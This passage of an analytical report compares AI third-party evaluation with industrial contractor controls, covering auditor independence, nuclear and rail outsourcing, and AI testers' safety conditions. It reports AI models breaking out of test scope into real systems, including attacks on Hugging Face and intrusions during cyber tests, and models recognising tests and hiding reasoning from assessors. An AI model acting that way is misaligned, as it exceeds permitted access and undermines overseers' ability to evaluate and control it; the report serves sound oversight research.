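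The comparison with AI has limits. A court ordered the factories to be audited, and the regulator could close them down. Pollution is also easier to re-check than some of the things AI evaluators look for. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they may disagree about whether a model was hiding its aims. Still, the method would suit many AI tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same saved version of a model, and should get similar scores if the first team did the work properly.

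There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. The subtler risks are that an evaluator softens a sentence, accepts a narrow question or leaves out a doubtful result to stay on good terms with a client. Re-running the tests would not reveal any of these.

### How long auditors should stay

Companies have argued for decades about how often to change their financial auditors. A long-serving auditor knows the client's business but may have become too friendly with its managers to ask hard questions. The multi-year frauds at Equity Funding and Crazy Eddie seem to support that worry. However, *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* cautions against drawing conclusions from known audit failures, because frauds that auditors prevent or stop within months don't become famous.

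Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies that were cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and they found no evidence that it was more likely when the firm had stayed a long time. They took this as support for the argument that forcing companies to change audit firms could make audits worse.

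Short auditor tenure may be linked to fraud because new auditors know less about the client. But managers who are planning a fraud may get rid of a careful auditor first, or the auditor may become suspicious and resign. In either case, the trouble would have caused the short tenure. In another large database of frauds, the link appears when researchers define short tenure as three years or less, but disappears when they drop the cut-off.

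Compulsory rotation gives a fairer test because the law, rather than a company in difficulty, sets the date of the change. Italy has required it since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of Italian companies' accounts was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years, which is consistent with the American result. The European Union has limited audit firms' tenure since 2016, normally to ten years with some extensions, so most companies have had at most one forced change under that rule.

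The argument for rotating auditors is more about bargaining power than friendship. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) reasoned that an audit firm that will lose the client anyway has less to fear from upsetting it, so the firm can charge a realistic fee and insist on corrections to the accounts. They also set out the opposing view, that auditors who are not continuously involved with a client may become disinterested when they should be sceptical.

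A company can avoid some of this conflict by keeping the firm and changing the person in charge. In 2002 the United States considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms, with the support of three former heads of its financial regulator, but did not adopt the rule. Instead, it requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. The firm keeps its files and most of its team, and the new partner reviews judgements that the previous one might have been reluctant to reopen. This limits the influence of friendship quite well but does much less about the financial incentive, because the firm still wants to keep the client.

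An AI developer could do the same by asking an evaluator to change its lead investigator every year or two while keeping the rest of the team. If evaluators forget slowly, replacing the whole organisation every six months would lose most of what a long-serving one knows. Changing the lead is harder for small organisations with few qualified people, and most AI evaluators are small. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about financial auditing, where learning a new client's books is expensive. They suggested assigning an auditor for longer than a year in such cases, but still not letting the client choose the auditor.

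### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR kept to its policy of taking no payment when it investigated how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the value at about $400,000. METR can't pay salaries with free model use, so it is a weaker inducement than a fee. It was still essential to the work, because the three people investigating relied on AI to read much of the material, which included about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

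The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two. After those two days, METR had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days in early August. METR then pointed out that the data were still incomplete, and it received a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit in mid-August.

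The investigators at first assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the models' messages, meant a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of one of the agents. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published the mistake.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. They did not look into the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs. They also could not run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

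OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct extracts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report included more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, which is useful to know, though readers can't verify it.

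In a footnote, METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive claims. This is direct evidence that refusing a fee does not remove the pressure on an evaluator, since a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

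Some critics overestimated other industries when they objected that none would call such an investigation independent. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. But METR lacked two protections at OpenAI that financial auditors have. A company's financial auditor normally has a legal right to see its books, and the company cannot edit the auditor's opinion.

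### A longer relationship with Anthropic

METR obtained better terms for its investigation of the accidents in Irregular's tests. The first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. But both sides must consent to an extension, so Anthropic could end the work after eight weeks.

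The investigation was useful early on, because preparing records for METR helped Anthropic's staff find the January incident, which they had missed in their own search.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will sabotage people's work or act dangerously on their own, which gives some idea of what a continuing relationship can add. For the first review, in October 2025, METR saw unredacted drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their texts during the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that a model could not hide its reasoning, particularly simple reasoning such as working out that it was being tested.

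In March 2026 METR raised much the same weakness in its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected it had missed more. METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

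A newcomer reviewing the second report would have had to discover that weakness from scratch. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times, which could mean that METR was getting too comfortable or that the conclusion was right. METR published its disagreements each time, and those in the second review were fairly serious.

The second review also shows that even a well-informed outsider can do little about facts the company itself has missed. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model, although Anthropic already had the transcripts. More independence would not have helped METR find it, because METR would have needed the right to search the records itself and a reason to search those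 transcripts.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

In Gujarat, better audits reduced pollution because some factories responded to them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines whether AI developers respond to outside evaluations. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports and then narrowed the list.

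| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about the most capable models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those 211, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The public record shows no adequate response to 86% of the significant-risk findings. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, with binding action in only one case.

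The 86% may include findings that developers acted on without saying so. A response counted only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. Developers sometimes have good reasons to fix a problem quietly, since announcing a repair can reveal the weakness to attackers. A company may also have replaced the model before the report came out. The share of findings that led to some improvement is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

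One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) with many others. It argues for more rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, and someone who wants stronger audits might be inclined to count strictly. But the Belfer Center researchers set their criteria for significant risk in advance, and a developer could easily prove them wrong by publishing what it had done about each finding.

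The lack of public responses is a problem for evaluators even when developers have made repairs. An evaluator that does not know whether a developer has fixed a weakness cannot test the repair, and may waste its next few days of access finding the same fault again. Newcomers are especially disadvantaged because they have no contact at the company to ask what happened after the last report.

AI evaluation differs most from the Gujarat experiment in what happens to a company after a bad result. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had disconnected the power or water of about one factory in ten. An AI developer that receives an alarming report can usually decide whether to delay a release or restrict a model. Independent evaluators might therefore produce more honest findings without changing developers' behaviour very much.

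## Controls on contractors and the evidence that they work

Few controls on contractors have had as good a test as the payment reform in Gujarat, where researchers randomly chose which factories took part. Governments and companies usually introduce a control after an accident and apply it to everyone at once. That leaves no comparison group, and the accident will have prompted other changes too.

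The evidence on these controls comes in three grades. In an experiment, researchers assign the control at random. A before-and-after record counts accidents or faults before and after a change, so other events around the same time could explain the result. Expert judgement is the opinion of inspectors, investigators or practitioners, who may well be right but can't say how large the effect is.

Disasters are a particular problem for before-and-after records because they are rare. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every fifty years and adopts a control that does nothing. It still has about a 60% chance of going 25 years without a disaster, and its managers could easily believe the control had worked. Counts of common faults, such as broken rails, are much more informative.

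### The intelligent customer duty

In 1998 a contractor's digger cut through the main power supply at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland run by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). It was the last of several safety lapses there, according to BBC News. The safety and environmental regulators audited the site that summer, and their terms of reference included "the effects of contractorisation", meaning outsourcing (Hansard, 1998).

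The auditors found that Dounreay had taken on more contract staff, lost experienced workers and blurred the responsibilities for health and safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they thought these changes had weakened the site. UKAEA accepted that its culture needed to change, but emphasised that the audit had also found the site under proper control and "presently safe". The audit is therefore good evidence that the operator had lost some of its own capability, but weaker evidence that the loss had made an accident likely.

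UKAEA was slow to act on the 143 recommendations. About two years later the regulators had formally closed only nine, though around twenty more were nearly finished, according to edie's *HSE/SEPA satisfied with progress at Dounreay*. By 2001 they had closed 89. Most of the rest concerned decommissioning and waste, and some of that work would take decades. The chief nuclear inspector, Laurence Williams, praised the progress but warned that decommissioning would depend on recruiting enough qualified staff. HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* covers the remaining work up to April 2008, when a new company took over the licence.

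Condition 36 of the British nuclear site licence addresses this kind of decline by requiring the licensee, the company that holds the licence, to keep enough money and people to run the site safely and to control any organisational change that might affect safety. A licensee that wants to contract out a large part of its technical work is supposed to assess the effect on its own capability and share that assessment with the regulator, but at Dounreay the inspectors arrived after the experienced staff had left.

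The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now enforces the licence, explains what a licensee must keep in-house in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024). The licensee needs a "core safety capability", enough competent people to understand its safety case and stay in control of the site at all times. Some of them must be able to act as the intelligent customer for any contracted work that could affect nuclear safety. An inspector can ask the licensee:

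- how it decided that it needed outside expertise
- how it wrote the specification and judged the bids
- why it chose that contractor for that task
- how it monitored the work and decided that the result was good enough
- what it would do if a scarce specialist contractor became unavailable

If a contractor prepares the safety case, the licensee must know enough to check the method, data and assumptions, challenge the work, and lead in presenting the argument to the regulator, though it doesn't have to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. The Ministry of Defence team that accepted the Nimrod safety case without reading it properly would have failed to meet most of these requirements.

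The people who meet this duty need not be employees. ONR prefers direct employment, but it allows "embedded contractors", who work under the licensee's procedures and training, to form part of the core capability and even to act as the intelligent customer. This helps where specialists are scarce, but one contractor may end up judging another's work. The licensee therefore has to justify its balance of employees and contractors, and show that it won't suddenly lose the people it relies on.

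ONR supports the duty by pointing to accidents and near misses in which decisions about contractors were a direct cause. Its examples include the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, Deepwater Horizon, and the construction of nuclear power stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. These are good reasons to want an intelligent customer, but none of the companies involved was working under a British nuclear licence, so the examples can't show that a licence condition produces one. ONR's guide gives no accident or fault rates from before and after the duty was introduced, so the argument for it rests on expert judgement.

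This control has the advantage that outside inspectors check it. In 1999 HSE, then the nuclear regulator, sent a team with eleven nuclear inspectors to British Energy's two licensed companies to examine, among other things, how they retained expertise and used contractors. The team also visited some of the main contractors. A company can easily be wrong in believing that it still understands its own plant, and an outside inspection is one of the few ways to discover the mistake before it leads to an accident.

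### Network Rail's return to in-house maintenance

Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack after the Hatfield crash, went further than the nuclear industry and stopped using contractors for routine track maintenance. In October 2003 it announced that it would take over the contracts of seven companies, employing about 18,500 people, according to 4NI's *'Fundamental review' sees rail maintenance brought in-house* (2003). By the end of July 2004 it had completed the change and transferred about 16,000 maintenance staff.

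The number of broken rails is the best available measure of what happened next. The figures for 1995 to 1998 come from Hansard (2001) and the later ones from Network Rail's *Ultrasonic Rail Inspection* (2019).

| Year | Broken rails | Who maintained the track |
|---|---|---|
| 1995/96 | 752 | Contractors |
| 1996/97 | 709 | Contractors |
| 1997/98 | 755 | Contractors |
| 1998/99 | 952 | Contractors |
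| 1999/2000 | 919 | Contractors |
| 2000/01 (Hatfield) | 706 | Contractors |
| 2001/02 | 534 | Contractors |
| 2002/03 | 445 | Almost entirely contractors |
| 2003/04 | 334 | Contractors, then a growing share by Network Rail |
| 2004/05 | 322 | Network Rail, after July 2004 |
| 2005/06 | 317 | Network Rail |
| 2006/07 | 192 | Network Rail |
| 2016/17 | 95 | Network Rail |

Broken rails had already fallen by more than half from their peak before Network Rail announced the move to in-house staff, so comparing only the first and last rows could overstate the effect of that move. The number hardly fell in the two years after 2003/04. In 2005/06 the company missed its target of no more than 300, for the first time since the regulator began setting targets for broken rails, according to ORR's *Independent Reporter A*.

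Most of the early improvement must therefore have had other causes, and there are several candidates. Hazell, in *Rail management improvements and the reduction in broken rails since 2000*, describes a huge programme of rail replacement after Hatfield, much more rail grinding to remove small cracks, and monitors that detect trains with damaged wheels. In 2001/02 Railtrack also made its contractors use better ultrasonic equipment, which found more defects. All of these changes began while contractors still did the maintenance.

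Money probably mattered a great deal. Halcrow's *Independent Reporter A Annual Return 2004*, an outside check of Network Rail's figures, shows that the company replaced 30% more rail in 2003/04 than the year before and spent 25% more on renewals overall. Halcrow's *Independent Reporter A Annual Return 2005* shows that rail replacement outside the West Coast Main Line project fell by 8.8% the following year. The number of broken rails levelled off at about the same time, as you'd expect if replacing old rail had been driving the improvement.

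Other measures give the decision more support. Delays caused by Network Rail fell by nearly 7% in 2003/04 and then by about 17% in 2004/05, from 13.7 million minutes to 11.4 million. Temporary speed restrictions fell by 8% and then by 21%. All twelve of the regulator's main measures of track geometry, which describe how smooth and well aligned the track is, reached their best level since 2000/01. Maintenance spending stayed about the same, so higher spending can't explain these improvements.

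These improvements are still hard to credit to in-house staff alone. Network Rail also replaced its regional structure with national departments in the same year, and it was benefiting from the record renewals of 2003/04. Some of the largest falls in speed restrictions came from fewer problems with earthworks and structures, which have little to do with who inspects the rails.

The main benefit of a single workforce may have been better records. Before Hatfield, each contractor kept its own database of rail defects. On the night of the crash, engineers searched these databases separately to see how far the cracking had spread, and found that some contractors had recorded individual cracks while others had recorded clusters or lengths of cracked rail. A national system followed a few years later. Railtrack could have required its contractors to use one, but it is easier for a company to impose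 a common system on its own staff.

However, a company that brings contractors' workers in-house does not automatically gain their knowledge. In 2005, about a year after Network Rail had brought the last of the maintenance workers in-house, Halcrow's auditors asked for data from the local defect databases. They could not get it, because Network Rail's own area teams did not know enough about using the databases.

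### The Grayrigg derailment

Bringing work in-house does not guarantee safety. On 23 February 2007, a London to Glasgow train derailed at 95 mph on faulty points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people, including the driver. Network Rail had taken over maintenance of the line from a contractor in July 2004, so its own staff had been responsible for the points for two and a half years.

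The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008) identifies three causes, all necessary for the accident. A bolted joint failed, staff had set up the points incorrectly, and nobody carried out an inspection due five days before the crash. In January, a patrol had found missing bolts or nuts on the same points and replaced them, according to Railnews' *Grayrigg crash report released* (2007).

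Network Rail also did not fully understand how to design, maintain and inspect the bars that held the moving rails in position. After seven people died in 2002 when a train derailed at points at Potters Bar, investigators recommended that Network Rail study the risks of all its points. The company accepted the recommendation but did not consider the study a priority for the type of points later involved at Grayrigg.

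This closely resembles what went wrong at Railtrack, except that no contractor was to blame. The owner did not fully understand its own equipment, and a warning had not led to enough action. Network Rail thought the risk was low partly because the design had gone 35 years without a catastrophic accident.

Track faults caused two fatal derailments under the contractors, at Hatfield and Potters Bar, and one under Network Rail, at Grayrigg. Three accidents are far too few for a comparison. The before-and-after record supports the conclusion that the railway became safer and more reliable during these years and that in-house maintenance may have contributed, but it provides no evidence that in-house staff were the main reason broken rails became rarer.

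### Duties on both companies in US chemical plants

The United States left the choice of workforce to the plant's owner, but introduced a rule that gave legal duties to both the owner and the contractor. The rule followed the 1989 Phillips 66 explosion in Texas, which also led to the John Gray study of contract labour. It covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, and its section on contractors applies to maintenance, repair, major renovation and specialist work. The duties below come from eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

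| Stage | What the operator must do | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Obtain and evaluate the contractor's safety record and programmes | |
| Before work | Explain the known fire, explosion and toxic hazards and the emergency plan | Train each worker, explain the hazards, and record how it checked that the worker understood |
| During work | Control when contract workers enter and leave process areas | Make sure workers follow the site's safety rules, and report any hazard the work creates or uncovers |
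| Review | Evaluate the contractor periodically and keep a log of its workers' injuries | |

The rule's main strength is that it requires the operator and the contractor to inform each other, since the operator knows what is in the pipes and the contractor knows what it has taken apart. A contractor's duty to report does little good, however, unless someone at the operator is required to read the reports. On Piper Alpha, a duty to report would have covered the missing valve, but the contractor's permit already included a warning against starting the pump.

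The injury log addresses the gaps in plants' records that the John Gray study found, but it is difficult to tell whether the rule made plants safer. The earlier national statistics on contract workers' injuries were too unreliable to serve as a baseline, so the case for the rule rests mainly on expert judgement.

Serious accidents have continued under the rule. It requires safe procedures for opening pipes, but a crew at Deer Park opened the wrong one in 2024. It also requires operators to consider the siting of facilities when they analyse hazards, but trailers at Texas City were still placed near a dangerous unit. These accidents show how much safety depends on what people do on the day, but they do not prove that the rule is useless, because nobody counts the times when a crew checked the pipe first.

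Jamil Fazilov, a corporate safety director, told a trade conference in April 2026 that many organisations wrongly believe their agreement with a contractor protects them from liability (reported in Chemical Processing). US safety inspectors can fine every company involved in the work, depending on how much control each had over the hazard.

The rule also has a large gap because it does not apply to oil and gas drilling. It would not have required BP or Halliburton to exchange anything at the Macondo well.

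### France's limit on layers of subcontractors

A contractor can hire a subcontractor, which can hire another, until the people doing the work have never dealt with the operator. Information can get lost at each extra company, and the operator finds it harder to supervise people it has no contract with. In 2016 France responded with a decree limiting the number of layers of subcontractors at nuclear sites.

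The decree requires the operator to run its own installation, including its response to incidents and emergencies, and forbids it to hand that responsibility to anyone else. The operator must also limit the layers of subcontracting "as far as possible" for any activity important to safety. While a site is operating or being dismantled, its contractors may not use subcontractors beyond the second rank for such work.

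Even the people affected count the ranks differently. Newcleo's *Maîtrise de la sous-traitance* (2026), from a company developing nuclear projects in France, counts the operator's direct contractor as the first rank, which would allow two outside companies in a chain. *Réflexions sur les questions posées par l'encadrement juridique* (2018), from COFSOH, an advisory body set up by the French nuclear regulator, starts the count with the firm that contractor hires, which would allow three. COFSOH has the better argument, because French law has reserved the word "subcontractor" since 1975 for firms hired by a contractor.

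The decree's limit on levels of subcontracting may have changed less than it seems to. According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the nuclear industry had already agreed to a limit of three levels. The decree made much the same limit compulsory.

Operators can exceed the limit after an unforeseeable event, or if the regulator agrees that an extra layer would better protect people and the environment. If the regulator doesn't answer such a request within six months, it counts as refused. The exception for better protection is sensible, since a highly specialised firm may be the safest choice for a rare and complicated repair, even if it is fourth in the chain.

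The fixed French limit also does not apply before a plant enters service. It would not have covered the construction of Flamanville, which is one of ONR's examples of how badly contractor management can go wrong. However, the general duty to keep layers to a minimum now covers construction too.

COFSOH's working group, which met over about two years, also identified some ways in which companies could satisfy the rule on paper:

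- Several firms can form a consortium and sign one contract with the operator. This turns a vertical chain into a horizontal group without making anyone easier to supervise, and it might even work less well.
- The decree limits the number of layers but not the number of companies in each layer.
- An operator probably can't prove rigorously that it has limited subcontracting "as far as possible", because it often doesn't know who all the subcontractors will be until its contractors have chosen them.

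The group expected regulators to settle for consistent clues. It recommended that COFSOH study how the rules affected the organisation of work, and later whether they were effective. Until someone does that, the evidence for the limit is fairly tentative expert judgement.

Another reason for doubt is that long subcontracting chains were not the main problem in the accidents examined so far. Halliburton worked directly for BP, SabreTech for ValuJet, and BAE Systems for the Ministry of Defence, so a limit on layers would not have changed any of these relationships.

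Another part of the decree seems more useful, because it requires operators to supervise important contracted work themselves and set up a system for contractors to report problems to them. COFSOH observed that contractors may be reluctant to use such a system, because the operator also judges them on whether they kept to the contract. A contractor that reports its own mistake helps the operator learn but may hurt its chances of winning the next job. Operators could reduce this reluctance by keeping such reports out of bid evaluations.

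### Shared permits and common training

A permit to work has a narrower purpose: it is meant to prevent people from different companies from doing incompatible things to the same equipment. For welding and other work that produces sparks, the US rule requires the operator to issue a permit that gives the authorised dates, identifies the object to be worked on, and documents that fire precautions are in place. If employees and contractors use the same permit system, one office can see all the work on a site.

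Piper Alpha had a shared permit system, and investigators criticised how people used it but did not conclude that permits were a bad idea. The evidence for permits is therefore an unusual kind of expert judgement, since the main argument for them comes from their best-known failure. This argument is quite convincing because investigators could trace the accident step by step and identify the point at which a properly read permit would have stopped it.

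Researchers have few past permits to study, because the US rule requires the operator to keep a hot work permit only until the job is finished. A company that kept its old permits could count how many its staff had suspended, left incomplete or issued for the same equipment at the same time. With that count, the company would detect a failing permit system long before an explosion, and researchers would have a fault common enough to measure.

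Common training is meant to ensure that contract workers know the site's dangers and rules as well as employees do. ONR expects nuclear sites to give contract staff who are often on site the same status as employees in safety communications. The John Gray study gives mixed support for treating the two groups alike. The plant with the lowest injury rates came close to doing so, but its contract staff were also unusually settled. Across the study, training helped contract workers less than employees, so more courses alone may achieve less than hoped.

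Training records are also easy to falsify. The US rule requires contractors to document that each worker has understood the training, but an auditor who checked only the paperwork would accept false attendance sheets like those some Oak Ridge guards signed.

Oil companies have used permits, common training and contractor selection during the decades when IOGP recorded a steep fall in deaths. The fall can't be credited to any one of these controls, because companies adopted many safety measures over that time and IOGP does not separate companies that had a particular control from those that didn't.

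### Choosing contractors by their safety record

Pre-qualification means checking a contractor's safety before allowing it to bid or start work. CDC's *New Research Identifies 5 Best Practices for Keeping Contractors Safe* describes it as the first of five steps, followed by job risk assessment, training, monitoring, and a review afterwards. All the companies interviewed for that research looked at contractors' injury statistics, typically for the previous three years.

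Researchers have studied this control more than the others, mostly in construction and not in oil and gas. Their studies compare contractors with each other, which gives weaker evidence than an experiment because the contractors may differ in many other ways. The largest comparison, *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators* (2019), covers 2,198 construction contractors. Those with higher scores for safety management systems had lower injury rates. This is encouraging, but the scores and injury rates came from the same pre-qualification database, and a firm good at paperwork could do well on both.

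A smaller study, *Associations Between a Safety Prequalification Survey and Worker Safety Experiences*, covers 1,426 workers and 43 subcontractors on 24 building sites. On sites where subcontractors had better pre-qualification scores, workers reported a better safety climate, which is roughly how seriously people there take safety. The workers had no obvious reason to give answers that supported their employer's bid, so the scores probably reflect real differences between sites. But workers' opinions about safety don't show that pre-qualification prevented accidents.

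Other studies compare contractors in qualification schemes with the rest of their industry. The US National Safety Council found lower injury rates among contractors in the schemes, according to EHS Today's *NSC Examines Benefits of Contractor Management*. ISN announced a similar result for its own subscribers, reported in Industry Today's *ISN Contractors Significantly Outperform Industry Peers* (2023), but it sells such a service and so has an interest in the result. Clients use these schemes to pick firms with few injuries, so in both comparisons the firms that remain would have better records than average even if the schemes had prevented no accidents.

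Injury records are a poor guide to the safety of small contractors. If a trade averages three injuries per 100 workers a year, an average firm with 20 workers should expect 1.8 injuries over three years, and a firm of the same size that is twice as dangerous should expect 3.6. A client that rejects every firm with three or more injuries will, by chance, turn away about 27% of the average firms and accept about 30% of the dangerous ones. For firms with 200 workers and a cut-off of 27 injuries, those errors fall to about 3% and 5%. Injury records can therefore work for screening large contractors, but they are not much better than guessing for small ones close to the cut-off.

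Clients still rely heavily on these figures. Wilbanks surveyed safety professionals in the steel industry, and more than 75% considered injury history very or extremely important in choosing a contractor. That gives contractors a reason to leave minor injuries out of their records. Clients also commonly require a review of the contractor's written safety programme, but a firm can buy or copy a good document. Wilbanks examined such reviews and found them inadequate.

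Jones, in *A Qualitative Study of Contractors Views on Prequalification*, notes that most research has examined which criteria are best, and very little has examined whether pre-qualification works. Testing this would not be especially difficult. A company with fifty sites could introduce stricter selection at 25 of them, chosen at random, and compare serious near misses and reported injuries between the two groups for two years. The same design would work for shared permits or common training.

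### The controls compared

The grades in the table show how much is known about each control, not how useful it is. Only expert judgement supports permits to work, yet few people who have read about Piper Alpha would run an oil platform without them. A low grade is a reason to measure a control's effects while using it, and to doubt anyone who promises a particular result.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
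|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and payment of auditors, with re-checks | Assessors please the company that hires them | Experiment: false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the parts of the reform were not tested separately |
| Intelligent customer duty | The buyer no longer knows enough to judge the work | Expert judgement, with regular inspection but no accident rates |
| Bringing work in-house | The buyer cannot supervise its contractors, and records are scattered | Before-and-after record: most of the fall in broken rails came first, while delays and speed restrictions improved faster afterwards |
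| Legal duties on both operator and contractor | Each company knows something that the other needs | Expert judgement, with no reliable baseline |
| Limit on layers of subcontractors | Information and supervision weaken along a long chain | Expert judgement, tentative, with known ways around the limit |
| Shared permits to work | Crews do incompatible jobs on the same equipment | Expert judgement, supported by detailed accident investigations |
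| Common training | Contract workers know less about the site's dangers | Expert judgement, with mixed support from one large survey |
| Pre-qualification | The buyer hires an unsafe contractor | Comparisons between firms: better scores go with fewer reported injuries, but selection and under-reporting could explain much of this |

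## AI companies' rules for outside testers compared with those controls

On 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing the accidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic published conditions for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The conditions closely resemble a permit to work and would probably have prevented most of those accidents. But they cover the test itself and contain almost nothing about what the developer's own staff must know or what happens when one tester replaces another. Rules in the European Union, California and New York have much the same gaps.

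### Anthropic's conditions for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the accidents and restarted them under the new conditions. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

The test environment is still the first safeguard. By default, a model should have no internet access, and the only outside connection should be to the interface that runs the model. Someone must check this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests when Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in them, but it no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment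 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Before the real evaluation, the tester does trial runs in which the model looks for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise these runs closely, and the environment ideally sits inside a second sealed one. The tester also confirms that each task has a solution, because a model that can't finish a task often looks for another way to do it.

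Every prompt must set out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. In Irregular's tests, Claude had received a false description, which may have made it doubt that the systems it found were real.

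During the run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The weak point is verification, because Anthropic asked its partners to commit to these practices but the list doesn't provide for Anthropic to inspect the environment. An engineer who forgot to isolate a network could also wrongly record that it was isolated, much as SabreTech's mechanics signed off on safety caps they had not fitted.

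### OpenAI's review and the shared standards

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing in the following weeks. It planned to look at how it identifies high-risk evaluations and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run, and clarify procedures for reporting incidents. This list covers more topics than Anthropic's conditions, but it doesn't commit testers to anything.

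OpenAI also tightened isolation and network access across its own research systems that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These changes apply to work inside OpenAI, so they don't show what it now requires of outside testers.

Irregular announced a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would contribute. Irregular gave no publication date in August, The Record noted. The firm's preliminary lessons include documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer, rechecking the test before each run, and agreeing in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. The first lesson addresses the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

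No standards for embedded evaluators existed in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. One proposal, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), calls for common levels of access, secure ways of providing them, and feedback to improve both. It comes from a Google-supported project at the British defence think tank RUSI. By October Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise doesn't settle what evaluators may see or who is responsible for their mistakes.

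### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while few firms can do the work, but it excuses developers when evaluators are scarce.

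California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose any outside evaluation but does not require them to have one. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's law.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Expected for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must publish how it uses outside assessors | Much as in California |
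| Who has the duties | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

All three keep the developer responsible even when it hires a tester. This is the right starting point, and it resembles the French decree on nuclear sites. But none of the three gives the tester duties of its own, whereas the American rule for chemical plants does this for contractors.

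The reporting duties are also narrow. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests probably would not have counted. The state laws also may not last. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have overridden much of them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

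### Which industrial controls have a counterpart

| Industrial control | Closest measure in AI testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
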